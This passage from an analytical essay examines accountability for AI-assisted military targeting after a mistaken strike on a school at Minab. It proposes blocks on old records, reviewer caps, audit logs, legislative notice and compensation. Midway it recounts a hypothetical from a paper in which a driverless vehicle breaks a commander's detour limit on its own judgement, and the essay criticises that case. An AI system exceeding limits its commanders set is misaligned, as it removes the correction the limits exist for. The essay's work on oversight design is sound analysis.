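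A contract could require the supplier to tell the certifying officer about any failures it knows of and the conditions in which it has never tested the model. This would inform the officer's decision without giving the supplier a veto.

### Blocks on old records

Showing the date on every image and report would be an easy improvement, but it may not have been enough for Minab. According to Cohen, commanders bypassed warnings that were in the databases.

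A block would go further than a warning. Once a file passed a certain age, it could not go forward for approval until someone added a current image or a senior officer overrode the block. The officer would have to override it separately for each target, giving their name and a reason. The software would send a copy of each override to an inspector outside the command, so commanders could still take the risk, but not without the inspector being told.

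Suppose 300 of 1,000 files are too old and each takes 20 minutes to refresh. That is 100 hours of work, or five hours for each of the 20 reviewers in the earlier example. Commanders in a hurry would object even to that. Officers might also learn to override every block, much as clinicians override many of the drug-safety alerts in prescribing software. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates of 49 to 96 per cent. Blocks therefore have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. The age limit that triggers one might be hours for a file on a truck and months for a file on a bridge.

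A block based on the date of the newest image that someone examined would be better than one based on the date of the latest review. Staff had revalidated the school's record several times, so a block based on the latest review might never have triggered. The reviewer would still have to compare the newest image with an older one.

A rule requiring two independent sources would help catch errors that a new picture doesn't reveal. The software would have to show where each source came from, so that an old report and an analyst's label based on it counted as one source. Intelligence staff would object that some real targets have only one source and that showing a source's origin could expose an informant. A cleared colleague could confirm that the sources were independent without revealing them to the approver.

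### A limit on each reviewer

According to GZERO Media (2026), citing Katrina Manson, adding language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check them was eroding. A cap on the number of targets per reviewer would give reviewers back some time to check each one. If each target needs 20 minutes and a reviewer has ten working hours in a shift, the cap is 30 a day. A force would then need 34 reviewers for 1,000 targets and 167 for 5,000. If two people must check each target, 5,000 targets would require 334 reviewers, a sixth of the staff who worked in the 2003 targeting cell.

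A commander could get round the cap by calling more people reviewers, so only officers who had passed the exam would have to count. The cap also doesn't help a reviewer who, like Baker, has almost nothing to look at.

Officers also need a protected right to refuse. Baker already had the right to refuse, but that right gives an officer little control if her superiors count refusals against her or send the file to someone more willing to approve it. Under a protected right, Baker could put a target on hold by stating what evidence was missing, without having to prove that the target was civilian. The next reviewer would see her reason. Her superiors could judge whether her reasons were sensible, but could not penalise her for the number of holds.

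Commanders might reasonably fear that timid junior officers would hold strikes and let launchers escape. A time limit would reduce that danger. If nobody supplied the missing evidence within, say, 30 minutes, a more senior officer would have to decide and sign. The junior officer could still delay the strike, and the senior officer would know what evidence was missing.

### When the enemy moves faster

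Every measure so far slows decisions, and the military objection is that delay can also get people killed. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American units must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). An officer whose troops are under attack is unlikely to welcome a rule that slows their response.

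The objection is sound for some targets. Suppose an extra ten-minute check on 100 mobile launchers lets five of them fire, killing two people each time, but prevents three mistaken strikes that would have killed four civilians each. The check leads to ten deaths and prevents twelve. If each launch killed three people, it would lead to 15 deaths and prevent twelve. For 100 factories, the same delay would probably let no targets escape, so every mistake it caught would be a gain.

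The rules should vary with the target. Full checks could apply to anything that can't move or isn't about to attack. Imminent threats could get a shorter procedure, followed by a review of whether the threat was real. Commanders would be tempted to call everything urgent, so an inspector could compare how often they used the short procedure with how many of those targets turned out to be about to fire.

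Jamming, which Caine mentions, could cut a unit off from a distant database. A block that needs that connection could then stop the unit from defending itself. The unit would need a local copy of the no-strike list and clear orders about what it may attack while cut off.

### Checking targets with more AI

Central Command responded to Minab partly by expanding its targeting software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command also added more public information and strengthened the review of planned targets before a strike.

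There is a good case for automatically checking targets against military records and public maps. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database. A program that searched all the military's records could have found the 2019 note in seconds. Targeting experts have also suggested an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, which would probably have found the school.

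The independence of this check depends mainly on which sources the program uses. If it uses the DIA's record, it will repeat the DIA's mistake. Public maps and business listings are separate evidence, although an enemy could register a barracks as a school. If a human examines every flag, a false listing like that would only lead to a closer review of the target.

Putting the check inside Maven has a disadvantage, because two systems that disagree can reveal an error that one shared system hides. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Palantir also has an interest in showing that its product works, so somebody else should test the new checks.

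How staff respond when the AI check raises no flag is as important as the check's accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are civilian and reviewers without the check catch half of them. The table shows how many civilian targets would be missed with the check, assuming that staff resolve every flag correctly and that human and software errors are independent.

| What the reviewers do | AI finds 80% of errors | AI finds 20% of errors |
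|---|---|---|
| Work without the AI check | 10 missed | 10 missed |
| Still check every target themselves | 2 missed | 8 missed |
| Check only the targets the AI flags | 4 missed | 16 missed |

If reviewers trust the program when it flags nothing, it makes the force safer only if it catches more errors than they caught without it. Central Command doesn't seem to have published how many errors the program catches. It could measure this by hiding known schools and clinics among old target files and counting how many the program flags.

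Maven also can't correct the authoritative intelligence database, according to The Yeshiva World. That limit is sensible because the software makes mistakes, but unless a person corrects the record, another command using the same database could later find the same wrong label.

### Human control or human command

Most of these measures assume that someone should understand each strike well enough to stop it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that this standard, known as meaningful human control, is the wrong one. They say direct control gives up the speed that makes AI useful and may be impossible when an enemy is jamming communications.

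The proposed alternative, "meaningful human command", borrows from mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, then lets them choose the method. Here, the subordinate can be a machine. The commander answers for the orders and limits, and the unit's training, testing and procedures provide the rest of the accountability.

They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to ask before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. When its message doesn't get through, the vehicle takes the detour anyway because the commander's main purpose was to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches surgery.

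The vehicle made a good decision, but it broke a limit, and the commander could approve the decision only after the vehicle had started to carry it out. Late approval does little harm when a mistake adds a few minutes to the drive. If the limit had been "ask before striking anything within 100 metres of a school", approval after the missile landed would have been worthless. The example therefore supports command through limits mainly where someone can still correct the result.

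Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust on which mission command depends doesn't extend to machines. A lieutenant has a reason to respect the limits because she can face a court martial for ignoring them. Their plan to hold the whole unit accountable also brings back the problem of many hands, since an inquiry would still have to find out who set a bad limit or skipped a test.

No senior commander can examine every target. Admiral Cooper could not have read 13,000 files in 38 days. But he could decide how old a record may be, how many targets each reviewer handles and which strikes need his approval. "Command" describes his job better than "control" does, and he should answer for those decisions.

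The two standards therefore apply to different people. The commander sets limits, but before a planned strike on a building, a subordinate officer still checks that building, because the duty to verify applies to each attack. Against incoming missiles, there may be no time for any human judgement beyond the limits set in advance. A force that applied the command standard to everything would lose the check on individual buildings, even though planned strikes allow the most time to verify.

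### What a complete log can do

Central Command's answers about the February 2024 strikes in Iraq suggest that American records may not always show whether AI was involved in a strike. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement in the Pentagon's purchasing rules to keep a record linking each release to the data, model and settings behind it, so people investigating a strike might be unable to tell a bad model from a hacked one.

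Wei and Shu would log the model and its version, the prompts, the rules it triggered, what people changed and what happened afterwards. A log for a targeting staff could also record which images the approver opened, for how long, and which options the software left out. Storage is cheap, but protecting secrecy and morale is harder. Officers may resent a system that times how long they read.

A log can also contain a justification that nobody considered when making the decision. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Claude to automatically draft legal justifications for strikes. If an officer approves one without reading it, the file will still contain a careful legal argument and a signature. An investigator would need a record of how long the officer spent reading it to see that the argument played no part in the decision.

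By itself, such a record provides traceability, meaning that investigators can reconstruct who did what. Under Bovens's definition, accountability also requires a forum that can question the person and impose consequences. If only the command that made the mistake reads the log, it could make matters worse for someone like Baker, because his click is much easier to find than the meeting where someone restricted his access.

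Supporters of logging fairly reply that a forum can't do much without records either. An armed force could satisfy both sides by sending a sealed copy of each strike's records to an inspector general within a day. The inspector could open it after any credible report of civilian deaths. If the inspector also read a few randomly chosen files from successful strikes, officers approving a strike would have reason to expect questions about it later.

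### Reviews and reports

A credible report of civilian harm could automatically trigger the third stage of a damage assessment, which nobody had ordered for Minab by early July. Analysts who had no part in preparing the target should carry out this stage.

Reviews should also consider outside evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) reports that the group's researchers compared lists of the dead with names and ages on body bags and caskets, and found some immediate matches. Reviews take skilled people away from other work, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who conducted them. Because reviews also expose mistakes that a government may prefer to hide, the command under review shouldn't decide whether to start one.

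Legislatures can demand answers from that command, but they often lack the information to ask the right questions. Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising the use of an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would confirm who deployed and commanded the system and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also describe the intended targets and the foreseeable harm, but omit the classified evidence.

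A comparison of six oversight bodies, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Laws that give a committee access to secrets often bar it from reviewing particular operations still under way. The best-informed committees may therefore be among those most clearly barred from receiving a notice.

A written notice is also easy to fill with empty assurances. Malik and colleagues propose that the committee question the reviewers in private, because a false story is harder to keep up under questioning. They admit that nobody has tested this, and that political scientists expect legislators to neglect such laborious work until someone complains.

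Their plan would need changes to suit decision support. A committee could not examine 342 strikes a day, but it could receive notice when a force first uses a system for targeting, replaces its model or sharply raises the number of targets per reviewer. Inquiries could have a separate deadline, with an unclassified account due 90 days after a strike that killed civilians. Military leaders would object that this might reveal methods or endanger a continuing operation. A committee could grant an extension for that reason, but the command would have to request it.

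### Compensation without proof of a crime

Families can wait years for an inquiry and then learn that nobody committed a crime. Crootof has proposed making states liable for "war torts", a term borrowed from the law of civil wrongs. She first developed the idea for autonomous weapons, where there may be no guilty person to convict. In a 2022 article she extended it to civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful attacks. Under her proposal, the drillers' families would have to show that the attack killed their relatives, but not what Baker knew or whether he was careless.

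Crootof argues that payments would give victims formal recognition and some redress. She argues they would also give armed forces a reason to avoid mistakes, and that a careless leader would find this reason harder to remove. She doesn't expect payments to prevent war crimes or end accidents. The current gap in compensation is arbitrary in places. American law lets the military compensate foreigners for damage its forces cause in a road accident, but allows only voluntary payments for damage in combat.

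Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to compensation. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the families of wage earners received $300,000 per victim. At that rate, compensation for the 156 deaths in the Minab prosecutor's count would total $46.8 million, perhaps the price of 20 Tomahawk missiles. Compensation for a long ground war could cost far more. Governments would also object to paying for harm from lawful attacks, especially when an enemy had deliberately hidden among civilians, and they might refuse to join any treaty that required such payments.

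Putting a price on breaking a moral rule can also weaken the rule. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents for collecting children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a fee. Commanders might likewise come to see civilian deaths as an expense, so payments for those deaths should supplement discipline and prosecution, never replace them.

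Who pays compensation also affects whether anyone becomes more careful. If the national treasury pays, the general who skipped the re-vetting may never notice. Taking the money from her command's budget would get her attention, but it would also give her staff a reason to deny that the missile was theirs, so an outside body would have to decide the claims.
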